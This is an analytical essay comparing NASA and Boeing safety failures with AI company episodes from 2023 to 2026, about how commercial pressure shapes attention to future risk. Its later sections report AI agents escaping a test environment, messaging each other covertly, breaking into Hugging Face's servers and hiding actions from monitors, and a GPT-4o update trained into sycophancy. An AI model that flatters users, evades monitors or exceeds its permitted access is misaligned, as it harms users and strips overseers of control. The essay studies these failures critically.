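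*Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) lists deception by the company among the committee's conclusions. Deception is hard to reconcile with tunnelling, since people cannot deliberately hide something they have not noticed. But an employee could play down MCAS to avoid extra training without knowing that it might crash an aircraft. The committee concluded that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. So although the test pilot's result was known within Boeing, the people making decisions may not have understood it.

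### Bias, incentives or belief?

The table applies the four tests for telling psychological bias from incentives and beliefs.

| Test | Columbia | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Did managers neglect cheap precautions? | Yes, they turned down images of the wing | Yes, but the precautions could have led to costly training |
| Did they drop plans without new information? | Yes, they put off explaining the October foam loss | Mostly no, Boeing kept to its aim of avoiding simulator training |
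| Did attention return when pressure eased? | Unknown, as pressure did not ease before the accident | Unclear, as the crashes also changed Boeing's incentives |
| Did they welcome rules that bind everyone? | Not applicable, as NASA had no rival | Little evidence, as a training requirement would have applied only to the MAX |

The decision not to take images of the shuttle is the best evidence that something other than incentives influenced NASA's managers. Taking them would have taken a little time, whereas losing a shuttle would kill the crew and wreck the schedule the managers were trying to protect. But managers who sincerely believed that foam was harmless would have had little reason to want images, even with no deadline. Normalisation explains how they came to believe it, so the case for tunnelling rests mainly on Ham's preoccupation with the next launch.

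Managers kept putting off the answer about October's foam loss to protect a launch more than a year away. Present bias could explain the delay, but people who cared mostly about the present would not have worked so hard to meet a date that far off.

Incentives explain much more at Boeing. Suppose that describing MCAS fully would have cost a company $300 million in discounts and lost sales, and that a disaster would cost it $20 billion. A company that cared only about money would then describe the software fully only if doing so lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points. Managers who were sure that pilots would react in time would have expected a much smaller reduction. They also had a commercial motive for being sure, so motivated reasoning is plausible. But the same documents would exist if they had just been wrong.

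### The programmes that did not fail

Both programmes became famous because of their disasters, and nobody appoints a board of inquiry when a rushed launch goes well. Suppose that 90% of large engineering programmes are under severe schedule pressure and that this pressure has no effect on safety. About 90% of disasters would still happen in programmes under pressure, and investigators would keep finding tight deadlines and worried staff. To learn whether pressure matters, researchers need to compare how often programmes fail with and without it, as the studies of injuries in ordinary firms tried to do.

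The Columbia Accident Investigation Board ran into a smaller version of this problem. Columbia's flights accounted for five of the seven known foam losses from this part of the tank, probably because NASA had photographed Columbia more often. NASA had pictures of the area from 26 of Columbia's 28 flights but from only 14 of the shuttle Discovery's 30. Before the board realised this, the losses had looked like a pattern that NASA should have spotted.

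Hindsight also makes the right warning easier to pick out. The board described the foam loss of October 2002 as a "strong signal", but in another chapter it called foam strikes a weak signal compared with problems in the engines and boosters. NASA was tracking more than 5,000 hazards at the time. It had granted 3,233 exemptions for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and any of these might have failed instead. A 1990 study had put the chance of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight, with debris responsible for roughly 40% of that risk. A manager who trusted this estimate had no obvious reason to rank foam above the other hazards.

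Records from before the accidents are the best answer to this objection. Rocha asked for images while the crew was still alive, and Boeing's pilot called the simulator result catastrophic six years before the first crash, so people in both organisations recognised a possible danger in time. But the reports do not show how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident. Researchers might find out from NASA's files by comparing how managers classified problems when the schedule was tight and when it was loose, including on all the flights that returned safely.

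## Safety commitments that gave way at AI companies

Outsiders depend on what AI companies publish, what staff tell reporters and what former staff write, because no board of inquiry has searched an AI company's files as investigators searched NASA's and Boeing's. These sources are enough to reconstruct four episodes between 2023 and 2026 in some detail. OpenAI and three researchers it dismissed still disagree about why a fifth episode happened.

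### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), such systems could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems and promised to devote "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement.

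Less than a year later the team no longer existed. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never got close to 20%. Its computing power came through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs between budgets. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

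It is hard to say how far OpenAI fell short. The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but one of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to count it. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. On the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year would have been on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to this team alone, and expected other teams to contribute.

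A promise without a timetable is easy to put off. If OpenAI had provided 1% a year for three years, it would have had to provide 17% in the fourth, and could still have said it was keeping its word. Managers with present bias would find this reading of the promise attractive at every quarterly budget, because a later budget could nearly always cover the rest.

When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's priorities for some time (Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

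Office politics may explain part of the team's shortage of chips. In November 2023 Sutskever and other board members dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the shortage got worse afterward, but another said it had existed from the start. We also don't know how often OpenAI refused requests from its product teams. Any group of AI researchers would like more chips than it has, so the refusals show that safety work came second only if other teams were refused less often.

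In reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical work on future ones. A change of mind about which research was useful could have justified moving the money, but Superalignment's plan was already largely experimental. It included deliberately training misaligned models to see whether researchers' methods would catch them, and in December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Altman later told the New Yorker that he was out of step with much of the "traditional AI-safety stuff" (Tech Brew), so he may never have valued this research as highly as the announcement implied.

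The team reminded OpenAI's managers of the risk each time it asked for chips, so they had not forgotten it. Reminders should help people who are tunnelling, which means focusing on immediate pressures and neglecting everything else, but these seem to have changed nothing.

### Testing in days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities. GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing. The newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester called the change "reckless" and said this was a time for more caution (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

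The commercial pressure is easier to identify here than in the computing case. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites sources who explained that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

Staff also complained about which tests OpenAI ran. The company had committed to checking whether people could misuse its models, for example to make biological weapons. A thorough check involves fine-tuning the model, or training it further on specialist data, to find out how much help it could give. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI was testing "checkpoints", versions that engineers were still changing, instead of the model it released.

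OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation makes up for shorter testing only if it speeds up the work enough. Suppose a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and each week of testing without automation has a 10% chance of exposing it. Six months of testing (26 weeks) would expose it about 94% of the time. If automation let testers do five weeks' work in one, a week of testing would expose it 41% of the time. To match the six-month result in a week, they would have to work 26 times as fast. OpenAI may have come close for tests that a computer can run and mark, but fine-tuning needs specialist data and outside experts.

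METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said on the record that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time", using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*). METR expected that more effort would have revealed higher performance. Its public statement is better evidence than an anonymous complaint, though evaluators have a professional interest in longer evaluations. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that its own safety advisers had concluded the model did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three categories of danger the company tracked. That conclusion could be correct, but its reliability depends on the tests behind it.

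Heidecke's talk of balance suggests that OpenAI shortened the tests knowingly. But its managers couldn't have known what the tests they didn't run would have found. A deliberate decision to test less can therefore leave a company unaware of particular dangers, even if the people who made it weren't tunnelling or biased.

### The update that users liked

Two weeks after that report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. These harms were immediate rather than distant, but the case is included here because OpenAI described its decision to release the update in far more detail than companies usually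 do.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several measures, and this update added one based on how often ChatGPT's users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new measure and other changes together weakened its main measure, which had been limiting flattery.

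Suppose an honest answer scores 10 on the main measure and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If clicks make up 30% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 8.5 to 6.9. If they make up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.8 to 7.0, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, yet the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back but launched it because users had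 responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Like the engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing, the expert testers had a vague worry, and nobody had collected the evidence that might have confirmed it. Their managers had figures from users but only an impression from the testers, so the managers went with the figures.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. Something was clearly wrong by Sunday, and the company began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

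OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". By its fuller account, its managers hadn't foreseen the later harm, so this wasn't a case of present bias, in which people give too little weight to a future harm they expect. Clicks showed the company whether users liked an answer at the time, but it had no comparable measure of how months of flattery would affect them.

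Neither account mentions a rival or a deadline. OpenAI had little reason to say it was in a hurry, so the omission doesn't show whether it was, but there is also no known reason why a routine update couldn't have waited another week. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for stopping a launch, even if users like the model and the only evidence against it is a tester's impression.

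### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a published set of rules on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the first version, from September 2023, the company accepted that it might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

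Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares the two approaches using that document, which summarizes earlier versions.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would pause | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | Only in certain situations, which depend on its rivals |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | None | Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals are careful and it is less so |
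| Strictest safeguards | Required, though largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Anthropic's own future plans | Conditions for training and releasing models | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic is in the lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can already make that case, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

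Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models at the same time, and one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and its rivals are not all careful, so neither promise applies. The policy therefore doesn't require a pause in a close race against a reckless company, which is when an accident may be most likely. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

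Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It wrote in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this had not yet happened. An unnamed executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor), and the company told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason for the decision (Firstpost).

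In a statement on the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had persuaded few outsiders that the danger was real. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped and cared more about competitiveness. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, the research organisation RAND has described a standard of security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible" and as likely to need help from national security agencies.

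Anthropic knew some of this when it made the promise. It already had competitors in 2023, and by its own account it expected to struggle to meet the later requirements alone. It had hoped that governments would be helping by then. It later learned mostly that others would not solve a problem it had foreseen.

The history also fits what construal level theory predicts about distant pledges. In 2023, Anthropic left the safeguards for its most advanced models largely undefined, with good reason, because nobody knew what those models would be like. By 2026, it had become clearer how demanding the requirements were likely to be.

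Incentives explain which safety commitments Anthropic kept. It retained the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that it had introduced in May 2025, which it had managed alone and at reasonable cost. It gave up its unconditional promise to meet requirements that could have stopped it from competing. Its managers were probably still paying attention to distant risks, since they carefully separated the precautions the company could manage from those that could ruin it, and published a list of the safeguards they could not promise.

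Anthropic also seems to understand how it behaves under pressure. It wrote that some safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and that public goals would help to get the work done. That is a reason to want a binding rule, but Anthropic chose a looser one, and a member of its board defended flexibility over "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor). A company could want this flexibility because it expects a binding rule to stop it from responding to a serious danger, or because it wants to be free to put commercial priorities first.

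Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Anthropic could answer that it changed the rule openly and before it reached the levels where the strictest requirements would have applied. That makes the change more honest, but a promise does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it just before it becomes hard to keep. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix on competitors.

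### Three dismissals and two accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

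OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information and said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

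The researchers' accounts differ from this one and from each other. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of "the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (Chan).

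In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the company's working norms and denied being the source of a press leak about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra models. Korbak had been investigating why it had become harder to detect problems by reading the reasoning that these models write out as they work. The three said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting back METR's access.

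If Balesni is right, this is a direct case of commercial interests overriding safety. But he was describing a motive, and OpenAI has published nothing that would let outsiders check it. The reason given to Wang has no obvious connection with safety, while the one given to Korbak does. Even so, an employer could object to how someone shared information with an auditor without objecting to the audit. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep the details private, but doing so also means it doesn't have to defend them.

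Later events give each side some support. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so it didn't end that work as the researchers had feared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell well short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented them as meeting a different, weaker commitment.

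Whatever their cause, the dismissals could reduce attention to long-horizon risk. If safety staff become less willing to report problems or consult outsiders, executives will hear about fewer dangers and could later say truthfully that they hadn't been told. Twenty Democratic members of Congress asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

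### What former employees can know

Much of the evidence against OpenAI comes from former employees. They know things that outsiders don't, but they are not a random sample of the staff. Employees who think the company is careless are more likely to resign, and to explain why, than those who think it is doing well. Sutskever led the same team as Leike and left the same week, yet he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn).

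Former staff can have interests of their own. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both later joined Anthropic, a rival that presents itself as more careful (Fortune, 2024). Researchers may also overrate the importance of their own field. People who have just lost their jobs, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in October, have reputations to defend.

Until May 2024, OpenAI also required departing staff to sign an agreement that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it publicly (Kahn). Altman said he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change it. While the term was in force, other former staff may have stayed quiet to keep their shares, so their silence was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

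Former employees are most reliable about things that happened to them. Leike's team would know whether managers had refused its requests for chips, and several of Kahn's sources confirmed that they had. These former employees were less likely to know why, because not all of them were present when executives divided up the budget. A company's account of itself needs similar care. OpenAI's description of the GPT-4o decision is believable because it was embarrassing, but a company might still prefer admitting that it misread some test results to admitting that it was in a hurry.

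### Overlooked or outweighed?

The four tests for separating bias from incentives and beliefs give different results in each case.

| Case | Did the company neglect a cheap precaution? | Did it drop a plan without new information? | Did attention return when pressure eased? | Did it welcome rules that bind everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing pledge | No, chips were scarce and expensive | Probably, though its leaders may have changed their minds about the research | Unknown | No evidence |
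| Shortened testing | Mostly no, since each week of delay helps rivals | Disputed, as OpenAI cites automation | Unknown | No evidence |
| GPT-4o update | Yes, a test for flattery or a short delay | No, it had no plan to test for flattery | Attention rose quickly, but because the harm was visible | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's policy | No, it kept the affordable safeguards | Partly, since it had foreseen much of the problem | It never left | Yes, in writing |
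| October dismissals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not applicable |

The GPT-4o case is the only one in which a risk went at least partly unnoticed. OpenAI's staff knew that models could flatter people, but they didn't recognise the problem in this model before the launch. They did know about their testers' doubts, though, and chose to give users' approval more weight.

In the cases of the computing pledge and Anthropic's policy, the companies knew about the risk, but other factors outweighed it. Both companies had described the danger in their own documents, and the people responsible for addressing it kept raising it or writing about it. The explanation is much clearer at Anthropic, which named its competitors as a reason. At OpenAI it could have been revenue, the power struggle of November 2023, present bias or doubts about the research. OpenAI's quarterly budgets might show whether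 managers kept moving the team's share of computing to a later quarter, as present bias predicts, or never scheduled it at all.

The evidence on the other two cases is inconclusive. OpenAI knew it was testing o3 quickly, but outsiders can't tell whether its managers thought the shorter tests were good enough or knew they weren't. It is not even clear that the dismissals were about safety.

The best evidence of inattention therefore comes from the only case in which the harm was immediate. This counts against the claim that commercial pressure makes developers overlook the distant future in particular, but it's hardly reassuring. OpenAI discovered its mistake within two days because hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT and the problem showed in its answers. If a launch process lacks a test for a danger that takes ten years to appear, users won't reveal the omission within days.

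## AI companies that attended to future risk under pressure

Published research suggests that AI developers' researchers still attend to dangers that have not yet harmed anyone, despite commercial pressure to focus on the next release. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these papers as work on safety and reliability. Such work made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', with credit for joint papers divided among the contributing institutions.

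The companies focused on alignment and pre-release testing, and their attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, had declined. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on areas they considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers covered any of these, compared with 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues blamed commercial incentives, but also an "x-risk" (existential risk) ideology that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harm. People who accuse AI companies of short-sightedness usually complain instead that the companies neglect future risks.

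The detailed counts are more consistent with commercial incentives than with a general loss of attention. Company researchers published 24 papers on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. University researchers published 28, although they produced more than twice as many papers overall. Company researchers published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities. Inaccurate answers annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. These numbers are small enough that a few more papers would change the comparison.

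### What a count of papers can show

A paper shows that some researchers paid attention to a subject, but the executives who set release dates may not have read it, given it any weight or acted on it. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, published experiments on controlling stronger models even though managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips.

The share of a company's papers that are on safety can also rise because the company publishes less of its other research. Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year, ten of them on safety. If it starts keeping half of the other 90 secret, it publishes 55 papers, and the share on safety rises from 10% to 18% with no increase in safety research. Something like this may have happened, because Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024. The decline was steepest at Google DeepMind, which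 may be withholding papers for competitive reasons.

The paper counts may understate how much attention companies give to deployed systems, because companies can privately study their records of what users do. A company that found its chatbot was addictive might not publish the finding, whether or not it fixed the problem. The keyword search could also miss a paper on manipulative chatbots, because its terms for behavioural risks included "persuasion" and "addictive" but not "manipulation".

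Research done before a release may not be about the long term either, since much alignment research teaches today's models to follow instructions, which also makes them better products. The figures make it very unlikely that attention to safety collapsed completely, but they don't measure how much of the work concerned distant catastrophe.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

A company's sacrifices for safety are better evidence of how much weight it gives to future risk than its publications are. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed some of its training and the release of its next major model, Astra, while its investors were becoming impatient. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, that some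 shareholders wanted OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic.

The slowdown began with the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running a difficult cybersecurity test on several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems to look for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the early dates in the table. The later dates come from OpenAI's other posts and news reports.

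| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused |
| 10–12 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what the agents have been doing |
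| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have "Critical" cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training after a second pause |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its published safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter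 security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the training pause. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it meant to release. That pause had ended by 18 August, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while staff tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

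OpenAI also extended its monitoring, requiring automated systems to check the reasoning and actions of its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or testing. It estimated that the checks would need about 20% as much computing as the work they monitored, which is much less than 20% of all its computing. If the monitored work took up 30% of the total, for example, the checks would take another 6%. The checks also use computing every time a monitored model runs, so managers can't put them off to a later year, as they could with the computing promised to Superalignment.

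By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the large run was for future versions of the model and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Two days later the company released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days" (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks".

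Demand for Astra then exceeded OpenAI's computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Managers tunnelling on computing power would have been tempted to cut the monitoring, which OpenAI had just extended to the public version of Astra.

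### Foresight or reaction?

The two-week pause was a reaction. OpenAI had been warned in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what the agents were doing, so they had the affected system rebuilt and let the tests resume. Within days the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how this happened and did not mention a deadline. The failure fits Ocasio's account of attention in firms, since the people who had noticed the problem were not the ones deciding how to respond.

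OpenAI showed more foresight when it restricted Astra. It had first published its framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the Critical level, and it applied the rules before Astra had harmed anyone. It had also tightened controls in June 2025 without an accident to prompt it, because its models were approaching a lower threshold for biological risk. But OpenAI decided on the Astra restrictions less than three weeks after it discovered the intrusion, so nobody can say how strict they would have been without that discovery.

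OpenAI's handling of a second incident shows how much its approach changed after July. In May, it had continued training after agents reached the internet without permission. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and again paused training of its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access.

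We would expect this if the danger had seemed remote until July. But an unbiased company would also have become more careful, because OpenAI had learned from the intrusion what its agents could do, and another break-in would have been more embarrassing. OpenAI had also improved its monitoring by September, so the right people may have heard about the problem sooner. OpenAI was still losing money and trying to catch up with Anthropic, so an easing of commercial pressure does not explain the renewed attention.

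The slowdown also fits poorly with the simplest version of the race explanation. OpenAI announced its pause four days after Anthropic said, on 14 August, that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). By 1 September, however, Anthropic had disclosed that it too had paused some work after its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and had resumed most of it (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). OpenAI may also have felt able to wait because it believed it was about to take the lead. It said at the launch that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)).

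Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause as a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment. A delay of a few weeks shows that OpenAI would make some sacrifice to deal with a danger it had just experienced, but it is little evidence of what the company would give up to prevent a catastrophe twenty years away.

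### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic provided a clearer example of looking ahead. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended prospectus on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

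A rule based on forecasts can give a company time to prepare. Suppose new safeguards take six months to build and a company expects its models to become dangerous in four. If it starts now, its models will be dangerous for two months before adequate safeguards are ready, compared with six months if it waits until it can observe the danger. Present bias and tunnelling should both make a company reluctant to start early, because the work is immediate and the danger is months away.

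Anthropic had been less forthcoming in its August risk report, which METR criticised for understating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the amended prospectus, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

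Anthropic's managers may have missed the acceleration in August, or known about it and played it down. METR had access to internal data, so its criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it doesn't show which happened. Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the material could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate safety concern but would also be a good commercial reason for secrecy.

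The statement is strong evidence that Anthropic was paying attention to future risk, but weaker evidence of anything else. Like the warnings in the original prospectus, it may partly reflect legal caution. It came the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. That release did not contradict the statement, because the threshold concerned future models, but it means nobody has yet seen Anthropic give up a product because of the statement.

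### Calls for slower development

In the autumn, OpenAI's leaders began to talk about slowing down more generally. On 9 September, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, thought AI developers might need to slow down because AI was automating research and becoming harder to monitor reliably. Around the same time, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui).

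On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this a goal to work towards and admitted that it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI. The proposal would move some of the safety work from release to training, when the danger is further away.

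OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, urged governments to strengthen public testing of models and support independent assessment. It also backed "pacing the frontier", the industry's preferred term for making sure safety keeps up with capabilities. The document set out detailed proposals on cybersecurity but left those on pacing for later. Axios pointed out that the companies had signed a letter in favour of pacing and were releasing some models more slowly, but none was stopping.

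Outside oversight had already proved useful. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal system had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (BNN Bloomberg).

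People inside AI companies were also concerned about future models. In August Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (Axios), and in November Axios reported that employees at AI companies were afraid of models the public had not yet seen. Their fear is evidence that people inside the companies are paying attention, but it doesn't show how much influence they have over releases.

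### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people suspect that the companies benefit from these warnings. An Associated Press article that Global News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked, "What do they have to gain?" They may gain protection from competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the big American companies were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial advantage.

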